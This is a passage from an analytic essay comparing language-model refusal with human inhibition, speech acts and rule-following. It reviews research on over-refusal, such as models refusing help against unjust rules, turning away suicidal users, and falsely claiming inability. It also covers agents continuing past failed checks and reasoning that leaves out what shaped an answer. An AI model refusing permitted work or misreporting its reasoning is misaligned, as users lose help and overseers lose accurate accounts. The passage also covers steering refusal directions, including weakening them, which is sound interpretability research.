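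Reasoning models may also offer a substitute, since they write varying amounts of text before they answer. A researcher could count the tokens before the reasoning turns towards refusal and test whether the count predicts the outcome. But training also affects how much a model writes, so a long passage may reflect the model's trained style rather than a hard decision.

Turning reasoning on seems to change little. Pattison and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave usable help with 9.9% of requests to evade bad rules when reasoning was off and 9.7% when it was on. Li and colleagues compared four pairs of models with and without reasoning, and the frequency of each refusal feature differed by an average of only 2 percentage points. One model, Qwen3-32B, changed more, giving no explanation in 9% of its refusals with reasoning on and 18% with it off. These comparisons don't show whether a model reasons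 for longer when a request is harder to decide, which an analogue of reaction time would require.

### Refusal as a speech act

A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as promising, inviting or declining. An employee who answers a request with "I won't" has declined, even if the boss ignores it. Declining requires a prior request, and it normally commits the speaker not to do what the other person asked.

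Li and colleagues based their classification of refusals on research into how people decline requests. They gave 16 models 200 harmful prompts from two public collections, covering 14 categories, and coded each of the 3,200 replies for whether it did what the user asked, what reason it gave, and how it was worded. Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand and agreed completely on the action and the reason. GPT-5.5 matched the human labels 95% of the time on the action and 94% on the reason, and then coded the full set.

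The models returned a message that didn't comply in 77% of cases. The share was 95% for violent crimes but only 47% for specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions. Among these refusals, the reasons were:

| Reason given | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong | 70% |
| None | 23% |
| The model's rules or policies forbid it | 6% |
| The model is unable to do it | 1% |

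About 90% of the refusals were explicit, and the user had to infer the other 10%. People often apologise, hedge or explain before saying no, to protect the other person's self-image and their own. Researchers call this facework. The judge model found no hedges in these replies, and only 3% gave an explanation before the refusal. The models more often softened a refusal by being helpful. They offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and gave substantive alternative help straight away in 39%.

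So models decline in a recognisable way, but with less tact than the literature on human refusals would suggest. However, nobody gave the same 200 prompts to people, and a person asked for help with a violent crime might not hedge either. The lack of tact is clearer in responses to requests about suicide and self-harm. The models were most sympathetic there, but about 40% of their refusals still presented the request as wrong, whereas clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

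The reason given for a refusal also places responsibility, either on the user ("That would be wrong") or on the company ("I'm not allowed"). If models were like employees following a handbook, we might expect them to cite policy more than 6% of the time. But wording is easy to train. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92%. I wouldn't infer from this difference that only Claude Opus 4.6 of the two makes ethical judgments.

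A model can also say no and still help. It might tell the tenant "I can't help you hide a child" and then suggest keeping the pram indoors. Li and colleagues code what the reply does, so they would count this as full or partial compliance. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) would count it as a refusal, because it includes any reply in which the assistant states that it can't, won't or may not do what the user asked, even if it then does it. Like Li and colleagues, *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, classifies a reply that gives an answer as an answer even if it contains refusal language. Comparing refusal to a speech act depends on whether the model says no, while comparing it to inhibition depends on whether it withholds the advice, so a refusal rate based on one is poor evidence about the other.

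Philosophers disagree about whether a model can perform speech acts. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites some who deny it and others who allow only certain kinds, mainly assertions. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) discuss four objections to the idea that chatbots make assertions: they don't understand what they write, they lack beliefs and intentions, they don't track what their listeners think, and they aren't bound by the norms of assertion. On one version of the last objection, a speaker has to be open to sanctions, so losing credibility has to be bad for it, and there is little reason to think it is bad for a chatbot. Williams and Bayne think these objections are serious but don't justify dismissing the idea. They propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", an early form of assertion.

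They reject a different compromise, that a chatbot speaks for someone else, as a child does when a parent sends her to buy flour. One of their objections is that in such cases it is normally clear whom the speaker is speaking for. This compromise seems more plausible for refusals than for assertions, because a developer often decides which kinds of request its model should refuse. In the tenant's case, the model would then be passing on the company's refusal.

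It is harder to say whether a refusal commits the model to anything. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) reports an argument by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that language systems should not make commitments such as promises, because they cannot keep them beyond a given interaction. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies a related idea to AI agents, based on the principle that a promise is defective if the speaker can't do what they promise. This objection applies less to refusals, since the model can keep to a refusal by leaving the advice out of the same reply. But if the tenant opens a new conversation and gets the advice, the earlier refusal committed the model to very little.

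### Judging a rule or obeying it

The tenant's request separates moral judgement from rule-following better than a request for a weapon would, because the rule itself is questionable. Pattison and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,290 requests for help evading a rule. In most of them, the rule came from an illegitimate authority, was bad in itself, was being applied unfairly, or had a justified exception. In the control cases, the rule was sound. Automated checks removed cases in which the injustice was debatable or the method of evasion gave a separate reason to refuse. The researchers then collected replies from 18 model configurations in seven families.

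The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests where the user had good reason to break the rule. They declined 59.6% even when the request needed no independently dangerous knowledge. Pattison and colleagues call this "blind refusal" and describe it as a failure of moral reasoning. As evidence, they report that the models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of these cases, and often refused anyway. That figure is probably too high, because GPT-5.4, which classified the replies, found such discussion more readily than the human reviewers did.

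The models helped with 24.6% of requests to evade bad rules and 4.2% of requests to evade sound ones, so the quality of the rule made some difference. But helping more often doesn't necessarily show better judgement. Grok-4 helped evade bad rules most often, in 58% of cases, but it also helped evade sound ones in 33.5%.

One objection to the phrase "failure of moral reasoning" is that it presupposes the model was reasoning morally, or at least could. A spam filter that blocks a letter of condolence hasn't failed at moral reasoning, because it does none. Millière's view supports the objection, since he compares fine-tuned models to people who follow moral rules of thumb without deliberating. Kilov and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, likewise distinguish moral reasoning from predicting the verdicts most people would give, and cite earlier work in which rewording a question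 without changing its moral content reversed a model's verdict.

Tests of moral competence give mixed results. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, Kilov and colleagues found that models generally did better than non-experts on standard moral scenarios. When the researchers wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports on a *Nature* paper in which researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue that current tests don't prove moral competence. These findings are compatible with some moral reasoning in models, but they don't justify assuming it whenever a model refuses.

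Pattison and colleagues could reply that "failure" describes the result, in that the model didn't help when a good moral reasoner would have. This avoids the objection, but then the phrase doesn't identify which human act the refusal resembles. It is also debatable whether a good reasoner would always have helped, given that the model can't check the tenant's story. The coding counts a reply as help only if it contains steps for getting round the rule. Telling the tenant that the lease was probably unlawful and explaining how to complain would count as declining, though it might be better advice.

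A model that recognises a rule is bad but still won't help break it resembles an employee who follows a policy they think is foolish. It also resembles a system in which one process writes moral discussion and a largely separate one produces the refusal. To distinguish judgement from obedience, a researcher would have to vary the facts and the model's instructions independently. It would be evidence of judgement if the model started to help once the tenant added that the law forbids such leases, and evidence of obedience if it helped only when its instructions permitted advice on evading leases. Pattison and colleagues varied the facts but gave the models no instructions beyond the user's message, so their results can't show whether the models were using judgement or obeying.

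A model's reply might match a policy without the model following that policy the way an employee does. An employee can consult the handbook, and a reasoning model may do something similar when it writes out its policy and applies it. But a model trained on examples that merely agreed with the policy could conform to it without representing it as a rule.

### Learned incapacity

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, compares refusal to learned helplessness, in which an animal or person that could not control bad events stops trying even where trying would work. Lee describes a model that readily analysed outside companies, and even fictional ones, but repeatedly claimed it could not analyse its own provider. Lee calls this selective withholding "learned incapacity".

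The evidence is one dialogue of 86 turns. Lee sorted the replies into normal performance, refusal of a feasible task, and talk about the model's own role or policies. Each reply depends on earlier ones, so the turns are not independent observations, and one early refusal may have encouraged the later ones. The model may also have had less information about its provider's internal policies than about the other subjects. Lee presents the dialogue as a case study and explicitly draws no conclusions about mechanisms or other models.

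Lee also gives a formula for the tendency to refuse, where A is the pressure from safety policies, C is the model's competence and β sets how sharply the tendency rises:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(A − C)))

The tendency is one half when pressure and competence are equal. But Lee infers both from the conversation and does not measure them separately, so the formula can describe the dialogue but not predict it. Lee also treats the size of the gap between pressure and competence, whichever is larger, as the severity of learned incapacity. Taken literally, that would make a highly competent model under no pressure severely incapacitated.

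A deeper problem with the comparison is that helplessness comes from learning that one's actions make no difference. In the training Lee describes, the model's replies make a large difference, because answering in sensitive areas earns a low reward and refusing avoids it. Learning to refuse under those conditions is closer to following an employer's rule than to giving up. If the model had learned passivity, we would expect it to give the tenant a false claim of inability, such as "I don't have access to information about leases". Li and colleagues found that only 1% of refusals of harmful requests cited inability, so this pattern seems rare among safety refusals.

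## Behavioural tests of inhibition given to language models

Researchers have given language models versions of the Stroop, flanker, go/no-go and stop-signal tasks. If refusal depends on inhibition, these tasks might measure the ability it requires. But a task that measures inhibition in people may measure something else in a model, such as comprehension of the question.

### Conflict between two answers

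In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a letter flanker task to six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, using thirty versions of the prompt. A model might have to answer "yes" if the middle letter of a string was C and "no" if it was B. Llama 3.1 8B was right 94% of the time when the surrounding letters corresponded to the same answer as the middle one, but only 47% of the time when they corresponded to the other answer. Across the six models, accuracy on these conflicting strings was roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 93% to 96% in people.

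High accuracy on matching strings is weak evidence that a model found the middle letter, because every letter leads to the right answer. The models may have had trouble locating the middle. Two models that wrote out their reasoning before answering got 91% and 98.5% of the conflicting strings right, and some of that reasoning was about which letter counted as the middle.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, tested 54 models with downloadable weights on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared them with published data from people. Three of the tasks concern control over responses:

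| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5% | 37% |
| Flanker: extra errors when the surrounding symbols conflict | 6% | 13% |
| Go/no-go: responses on no-go trials | 21% | 25% |

Only the Stroop difference is statistically clear. The flanker effect is much smaller than the one de Langis and colleagues found. Hou and colleagues tested different models and used arrows instead of letters with assigned answers, so the materials may matter a lot.

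The Stroop result is hard to interpret because plain text has no ink colour. Hou and colleagues replaced the ink colour with a written colour label, which the model had to report while ignoring the word. The label and the word are both text, so practice at reading gives neither an advantage. A model that gives the wrong one may have mixed up which of them the question was about.

Models that accept images can take the Stroop test with real coloured words, but the question can still be ambiguous. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) asked six such models "What color is the word in this image?", which could mean the ink or the colour the word names. Accuracy at reporting the ink ranged from 24% to 97%, and the amount of interference depended on how specific the prompt was. Some of the errors may therefore come from a reasonable reading of the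 question.

### Long lists of coloured words

*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) reports the most severe failures, in tests that put up to forty coloured words in a single image. The main figures appear in *AI fails classic attention test*, from PNAS Nexus, the journal that later published the study. When every word named a different colour from its ink, GPT-4o named 91% of the ink colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was steady up to twenty words and fell to 24% at forty. People remain accurate on long lists.

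Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives lower figures for forty words (1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude). These figures probably come from lists that mixed matching and conflicting words, where accuracy on the conflicting words fell almost to zero.

A forty-word list tests more than conflict, because the model also has to keep its place and keep following the instruction, whereas the usual Stroop trial shows a person one word. However, length alone doesn't explain the collapse, because the models were almost perfect when strings of X's replaced the words. The collapse seems to require both a long list and meaningful words.

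Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers, the type of network behind these models, lack executive control, a mechanism that lets a goal override a habitual response. Wrong answers are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. GPT-4o's performance had declined at ten words, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was stable at twenty, so training makes a large difference. Patel told Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data, though he would regard this as a skill specific to the task. He also discounts models that solve the task by running code, since a person who blurred their vision to avoid reading the words would also be evading the test.

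Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close to the opposite conclusion in *Machine Psychophysics*. They gave 108 models that process both images and text 2,220 two-choice trials. The models did worse when information conflicted, but some were nearly perfect on the standard tasks. GPT-4o did well on these and struggled only with harder versions in which the answer options also conflicted. Luo and colleagues take the results as a sign that a limited form of human-like executive function may have emerged.

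Both groups found interference, but interference can occur without inhibition, so it can't settle their disagreement. On the trials a model got right, the correct answer may just have had more support.

Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, looked for a more specific sign of control. People do better on a conflicting Stroop trial if the previous trial also conflicted, perhaps because the first conflict makes them concentrate. Twelve of 13 models showed the same pattern. In one small model, Hu also found a group of sparse features that responded to conflict, and disabling them increased errors on conflicting trials while barely affecting the others. This is better evidence than a Stroop score alone because it identifies features that help specifically with conflict. But the effect of the previous trial may arise simply because a conflicting trial makes it obvious that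 the question is about ink colour, and the model can still refer to that trial when it answers the next one.

The models have probably also read about these tasks. When Patel and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet a list of ten conflicting words without any instructions, it recognised the Stroop test but named only seven of the colours correctly, so familiarity with the test doesn't guarantee success. Familiarity is a bigger problem for results that look human, because descriptions of the Stroop effect in the training text also describe how people respond. It can't easily explain an accuracy of 15%, because people don't score that low.

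Newer models have superseded most of those tested, including Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They have also superseded GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, for which Patel and colleagues reported similar results. The percentages are therefore not estimates of what current models can do.

### Withholding a response

The go/no-go task looks more like refusal than Stroop and flanker tasks do, because it requires withholding a response on some trials, while the other two always call for an answer. *Boundaries of executive functions in large language models* (Zhang, Qiu and Zhao) compared GPT-4o with 1,970 people. People were about 11 percentage points less accurate on no-go trials than on go trials, while GPT-4o made no errors on either type.

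A perfect score could mean perfect inhibition, but it could equally mean that GPT-4o had no habitual response to inhibit and got every trial right just by applying the rule to each item.

The models Hou and colleagues tested made no-go errors about as often as people did. But in the text version of the task, a model has to write "WITHHOLD" on a no-go trial, just as it writes "PRESS" on a go trial. Because the model writes a response either way, the task is more like refusal but less like a test of inhibition.

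Zhang and colleagues also used the stop-signal task. GPT-4o's output uncertainty was higher on successful stop trials than on successful go trials, but it did not correlate with activity in any brain region in people doing the task. It's also unclear what a model would be stopping, unless the stop signal arrives partway through its reply.

### Substitutes for reaction time

Most of the human research relies on reaction times, which de Langis and colleagues state they cannot measure in language models. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that conflict slowed GPT-4o by 89 milliseconds on the Stroop task, compared with 52 milliseconds in people. A commercial model's delay depends heavily on the hardware, so the two numbers do not measure the same thing, even if conflict did reliably lengthen the delay.

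Perplexity is a more direct measure, and is higher when a model assigns a low probability to the text it writes. GPT-4o's perplexity rose on conflicting Stroop trials and on no-go trials, as expected if it reflects difficulty. But when Zhang and colleagues made a memory task harder, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 100% to 82% and its perplexity fell too. Because perplexity doesn't always rise with difficulty, it can't stand in for reaction time in general.

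De Langis and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning on the flanker task was equally long, measured in tokens, for matching and conflicting strings. If the length of reasoning doesn't reflect conflict between letters, using it to measure conflict about whether to refuse would be risky.

*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of Luo and colleagues' work, compares models of different sizes. People who must answer a difficult conflict trial very quickly often choose the misleading answer, and they do better with more time. Among 47 models, the smaller ones scored at about chance on the hardest conflict trials, while larger ones scored below chance, which suggests that the misleading information drew them to the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues compare this pattern to how people answer when they have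 little processing time.

The comparison is ingenious but imperfect, because the human results follow the same people as they get more time to think, while the model results compare models of different sizes. Larger models may be better at reading the image and understanding the question, which could produce part of the pattern.

### Stopping when a check fails

A benchmark based on factory quality control comes closer to testing a real decision about whether to continue. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 97 tasks to 13 models working as agents, running the analyses themselves and choosing each next step. DMAIC stands for the five stages of an industrial method: define, measure, analyse, improve and control.

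In one kind of task, the agent has to check a measuring gauge before relying on its measurements. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation, or cannot distinguish at least five categories, the later analysis is invalid and the agent should stop or take a different route. Peng and colleagues made versions of the data in which the check passes (GO) and versions in which it fails (NO-GO), so an agent can't do well by always continuing or always stopping.

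At these matched points, the agents chose correctly in 92% of GO decisions but only 19% of NO-GO decisions. In 272 NO-GO decisions, the agent had the evidence it needed, having reported a correct value for the check, but it still took the wrong route in 201 of them.

The scoring is strict because it counts a forbidden analysis as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the NO-GO decisions they reached. In that sample, the gap between GO and NO-GO accuracy was 73 points under the strict scoring and 25 under the experts' judgement. The agents did fail to stop, but the 19% figure makes it look as if this led to bad conclusions more often than it did.

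Peng and colleagues then added explicit permission to stop. Under the new instructions, a justified stop counted as completing the task, and continuing invalidly would earn no credit.

| Agent | NO-GO accuracy, before → after | GO accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% → 79% | 82% → 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% → 44% | 81% → 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 17% → 27% | 82% → 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% → 23% | 79% → 77% |

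With permission to stop, GPT-6 Astra became more cautious and also much better at telling when to stop. Under the original instructions, it chose correctly in 82% of GO decisions and wrongly in 77% of NO-GO decisions, so it was hardly distinguishing between them. With permission, it chose correctly in 67% of GO decisions and wrongly in 21% of NO-GO decisions. In a replication that supports this finding, the average number of matched points at which it was right in both versions rose from 2.3 to 10 out of 16.

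A few sentences of instruction accounted for most of this difference, so GPT-6 Astra's original score did not measure a fixed ability to stop. The effect also varied between models. In the replication, stating the rules about failed checks raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's NO-GO accuracy by 25 points and barely lowered its GO accuracy, but it lowered GPT-6 Astra's GO accuracy by 42 points.

DMAIC-Bench resembles refusal more closely than a Stroop test does. The agent has to work out for itself, partway through a task, that it shouldn't continue. It has also been shown to tend to continue, a tendency that wasn't evident from GPT-4o's perfect go/no-go score. The benchmark's two kinds of error correspond roughly to helping with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one.

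An agent that stops because a gauge is unreliable still differs in important ways from one that refuses a request. It is serving the user, who presumably wants a valid result, and its reason for stopping is statistical and unrelated to harm. Peng and colleagues call the capability they measure "self-restraint", but they define it by whether evidence changes the agent's next action, which also describes good judgement. They also note that "action bias", their term for the tendency to continue, doesn't imply a cause.

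In DMAIC-Bench, agents reported that a check had failed and then carried on. Pattison and colleagues found roughly the reverse in blind refusal, where models discussed whether a rule deserved obedience but still refused to help break it. In both cases, what the model wrote about the situation was a poor guide to what it did next.

### Conflict in written reasoning

If a model has competing tendencies to help and to refuse, its written reasoning might show signs of the conflict before the answer. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models 100 requests for tactical help with something mildly questionable. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model since superseded by newer DeepSeek models, rejected the framing of 57 of them. When the prompt told it to keep ethical considerations out of its reasoning, it resisted none of the requests.

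The other five models classified DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in these 100 cases. In 83, DeepSeek-R1 raised the ethical concern and set it aside as a constraint of the task. In the other 17, the concern did not appear. DeepSeek-R1 did not object before complying in any of the 100 cases.

The 83 cases are not clear evidence of a conflict in which the instruction overrode ethical considerations. The prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to leave out ethical considerations, so the model may have mentioned them only while going over its instructions. Reasoning that mentions two considerations is also not evidence that they competed to determine the answer.

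The 17 cases without any mention are also weak evidence that conflict was absent. Jalal-Kamali cites earlier work in which reasoning models acknowledged using a hint in fewer than half of the cases where it affected their answer. A model's written reasoning can therefore omit things that influenced its answer.

An inhibition account of refusal requires the model to inhibit helping, but if DeepSeek-R1 inhibited anything, it was the objection. DeepSeek-R1 also complied in all 100 cases, so there are no refusals for comparison. Reasoning traces from matched requests, some refused and some granted, would be more informative.

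### Inhibition scores and refusal rates

None of these studies compares models' scores on inhibition tasks with how often the same models refuse. The 54 models that Hou and colleagues tested would be a natural starting point for that comparison, but none of the study's 13 tasks measures refusal.

If models with less Stroop interference refused more harmful requests, the Stroop test would help predict refusal, but the two need not share a process. Larger models might be better at both because they follow instructions better. Hou and colleagues found that the main dimension their tasks share is closely tied to model size. They also found that grouping the tasks by the ability they are meant to measure, such as cognitive control, predicted the scores of new model families no better than grouping them at random. These results give little reason to expect a general inhibitory ability that extends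 to refusal.

A lack of correlation wouldn't rule out a shared process either. Hedge and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's conflict scores on two versions of the same task, so a Stroop score may measure the underlying ability too poorly to predict anything else.

The result would also depend on which refusals the researcher counted. If refusing means inhibiting a tendency to help, a model with stronger inhibition might refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. If over-refusal is more like a flanker error, in which alarming words distract the model from what the user wants, a model with stronger inhibition should refuse fewer harmless requests. A single overall refusal rate would obscure this difference. Comparing versions of one model that differ only in their safety training would at least remove the effect of size and show whether training that changes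 refusals also changes inhibition scores.

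## Interventions inside models: what produces a refusal

A model's score on an inhibition task doesn't show how it arrived at its answers. Researchers can study refusal more directly by steering a model, which means changing its internal activations, and seeing whether it refuses more often. Most of these experiments use models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

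### How researchers find a refusal direction

The usual method is to subtract one average from another. Suppose a model had only two activations. Two harmful requests produce (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two harmless requests produce (1, 3) and (1, 1), which average (1, 2). The difference is

(5, 2) − (1, 2) = (4, 0)

The second number varies from request to request, but its average is the same in both groups, so it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. The refusal direction therefore involves only the first number. If a harmless question about yoga produces (1, 3), adding the refusal direction, (4, 0), gives (5, 3). This is close to the harmful average, so the model may refuse. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

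In 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied this method to 13 chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They computed candidate directions at every layer and at several positions in the text, and kept the one that controlled refusal best. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga for physical health because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Weakening such directions makes models refuse less.

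A fairly simple pattern can therefore have a large effect on refusal. This is evidence against the idea that a model has memorised a separate refusal for each kind of request, which is the crudest version of extrapolation from text. It doesn't favour any one human comparison, since a brake, a moral verdict and a company rule could all act through a single pattern. The subtraction also picks up anything else that differs on average between the two groups, such as the topic, the user's apparent intent and the reply the model is about to give.

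A direction that changes behaviour when researchers push on it may not be one the model normally uses. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5 7B in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. They disrupted connections that normally feed the refusal direction, which made the model lean strongly towards complying. Restoring only the activation along that direction, one number for each prompt token, recovered 94% of the lost leaning towards refusal. Disrupting random connections had little effect.

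In this model, refusal seems to depend on the direction even without steering. The 94% figure only measures how the model begins its reply, and the researchers don't claim that one number explains all refusal. Such a match isn't guaranteed for other behaviours. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the corresponding number explained less than a third of the behaviour they tested.

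### One refusal or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that a model can have many refusal directions. Some of them form a cone, a region in which every direction controls refusal. In two dimensions, the cone consists of all the mixtures

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ not negative and not both zero

where b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular refusal directions. Perpendicular directions can still interact, because changing one may alter the other in a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test of independence, and several directions passed it.

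If refusal is a brake, this could mean that there are several brakes, or one brake that several signals can trigger. It could also mean that the model has several grounds for judging a request wrong. But the researchers searched for any direction that controls refusal, so they may have found some that the model rarely uses. The number of directions therefore may not match the number of mechanisms behind ordinary refusals.

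Joad and colleagues compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful, vague and impossible requests. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet strengthening any of the directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The choice of direction had more effect on how the model refused. Some directions led it to cite policy, and others led it to ask for missing information or deflect the question.

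Joad and colleagues' work on sparse features suggests an explanation. They found that many kinds of refusal share a core of features, while more specialised features affect the style. This fits the comparison with declining as a speech act, because people also decline for many different reasons. It fits less well with the idea that refusal comes from a single judgement of harm, since a harmless request can be too vague to answer. The shared core could still act as a brake on answering, or it could simply be the features needed to write a refusal.

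It is also uncertain how far the core extends. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety as grounds for declining. It notes that Joad and colleagues didn't treat missing knowledge as a separate category, and that Son and colleagues left ambiguous requests out of their comparison of knowledge and safety refusals.

### Recognising harm and refusing

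Subtracting a model's activations on harmless requests from its activations on harmful ones mixes the harm in the request with the model's tendency to refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They examined Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting markers between the request and the reply.

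At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Harmless requests that the model later refused had activations similar, on average, to those of other harmless requests. Just before the reply, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and those for the same harmless requests resembled those for other refused requests.

Zhao and colleagues took a direction from each point and tested whether the two did different things. After a request, they asked the model whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a harmless request, steering had these effects:

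| Steering | Reply to the request itself | Reply to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Usually helps | "No" |
| Towards harmfulness | Refuses more often | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Towards refusal | Refuses more often | Generally stays at "No" |

If both directions represented harm, both should have shifted the second reply towards "Certainly", but only the harmfulness direction did. "No" is also a natural way to refuse, so the refusal direction may favour negative replies whatever the question. Zhao and colleagues similarly interpret the direction as mainly carrying surface signals of refusal.

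The harmfulness direction is good evidence for one part of the comparison with moral judgement, that the model assesses the request and this assessment affects its reply. Steering towards harmfulness made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, but it was much less effective in the other two models. Representing a request as harmful also differs from judging it wrong, since helping a tenant evade an unjust lease, for example, might harm the landlord's interests and still be right.

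The same study weakens the comparison between over-refusal and judgement. When a model refuses a request that it represents as harmless, something other than a misjudgement of harm has produced the refusal, perhaps an alarming word. That is more like an error on a flanker task, or like a clerk applying a rule to a case they can see is harmless. If so, explaining why a request is harmless may not help much, because the model already represents it that way. The study doesn't rule out a brake, but Zhao and colleagues didn't look for a prepared answer that a brake would have to stop.

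Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, feed into more general "harmful request" features, which then feed into refusal features. When they extracted features using only pretraining text, they found very few related to refusal. They therefore suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm during pretraining and that later training connects these to refusal.

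This would fit the comparisons with deciding in advance and with following an employer's rule, because training would settle, before any user asks, which harms lead to refusal. Lindsey and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. It can't be the whole explanation, because base models also refuse some harmful requests.

### Declining to engage with someone in distress

Models sometimes decline to engage even when the user has made no harmful request. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B with 10% to 19%. Most of the other models rarely declined. These figures include generic replies and replies that only referred the person elsewhere.

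The researchers computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. The direction still predicted which posts these two models would decline. When a post the model declined was paired with one it engaged with, the declined post had the higher activation along the direction in 73% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model and the collection. Changing the direction also changed how often the models declined, so it seems to be part of the cause of their refusals.

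A person who discloses suicidal thoughts usually wants support and isn't asking for anything dangerous, so declining to engage looks more like applying a rule to a topic than judging a request to be wrong. But Goel and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the models misclassify disclosures as harmful requests. A model might instead represent the conversation as one it isn't competent to handle, much as a volunteer might refer a caller to a professional.

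Llama 3.1 8B refused less often but gave risky replies more often when the researchers told it which themes of suicidal distress a post contained. On one collection of posts, its refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while the share of replies with at least one flagged risk, such as inattention or inaccurate information, rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Instructions developed with clinicians significantly reduced flagged risks in 22 of 24 comparisons, and they also reduced refusals in the models that had refused most.

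Goel and colleagues then tested whether the instructions helped only by reducing refusal. They kept the instructions in Phi-4-mini but restored the part of the refusal signal that the instructions had removed. The test sample included every post from one collection that the model had originally declined. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of the replies had a flagged risk, compared with 44.7% without the instructions.

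Most of the improvement remained after the refusal signal returned, so the instructions did more than suppress that signal. The comparison with an employer's rule predicts that new instructions would change the model's behaviour. We would also expect this if the model exercised judgement and the instructions described what a good reply looks like. Another AI model graded the replies, so the risk figures measure agreement with a set of criteria, not what happened to anyone in distress.

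### The reason a model gives

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found that steering can change how a model explains a refusal without removing the refusal. They used Gemma 2 9B, which normally deflects or declines questions such as "What is your system prompt?" by talking about itself as a language model. When they added a direction taken from harmful requests, the model still declined more than 80% of these questions but now talked about harm. Phrases associated with dangerous content rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with between 1.13 and 2.16 when they added a random direction.

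The effect is large, but some of the increase may come from blunter refusals rather than more talk about harm, because the counted phrases included "I cannot provide". Adding a direction from questions about the model to harmful requests had a much smaller effect on the wording.

In another experiment, strengthening sparse features associated with harmful requests made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions. Its refusal to explain how to learn Spanish, for instance, described learning a language as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Strengthening random features produced no refusals in 150 attempts. The samples are small (the test of wording used only ten prompts), and all the models are from the Gemma 2 family.

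The researchers caused the refusal by steering the model, so the danger of learning Spanish wasn't the reason for it. The model may have produced that reason to go with its refusal. Steering could instead have made the model represent Spanish as dangerous, but this seems less likely because the researchers took the direction for the wording test from just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that models mainly represent refusal, not harmfulness.

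People do this too, so the result doesn't distinguish models from people. But it does weaken one argument for comparing refusals to moral judgement, which is that models usually give moral reasons for them. The moral reasons Li and colleagues counted may reveal little about what caused the refusals. The model might still have judged the request, followed a rule or reproduced a familiar kind of refusal.

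### When declining is the default

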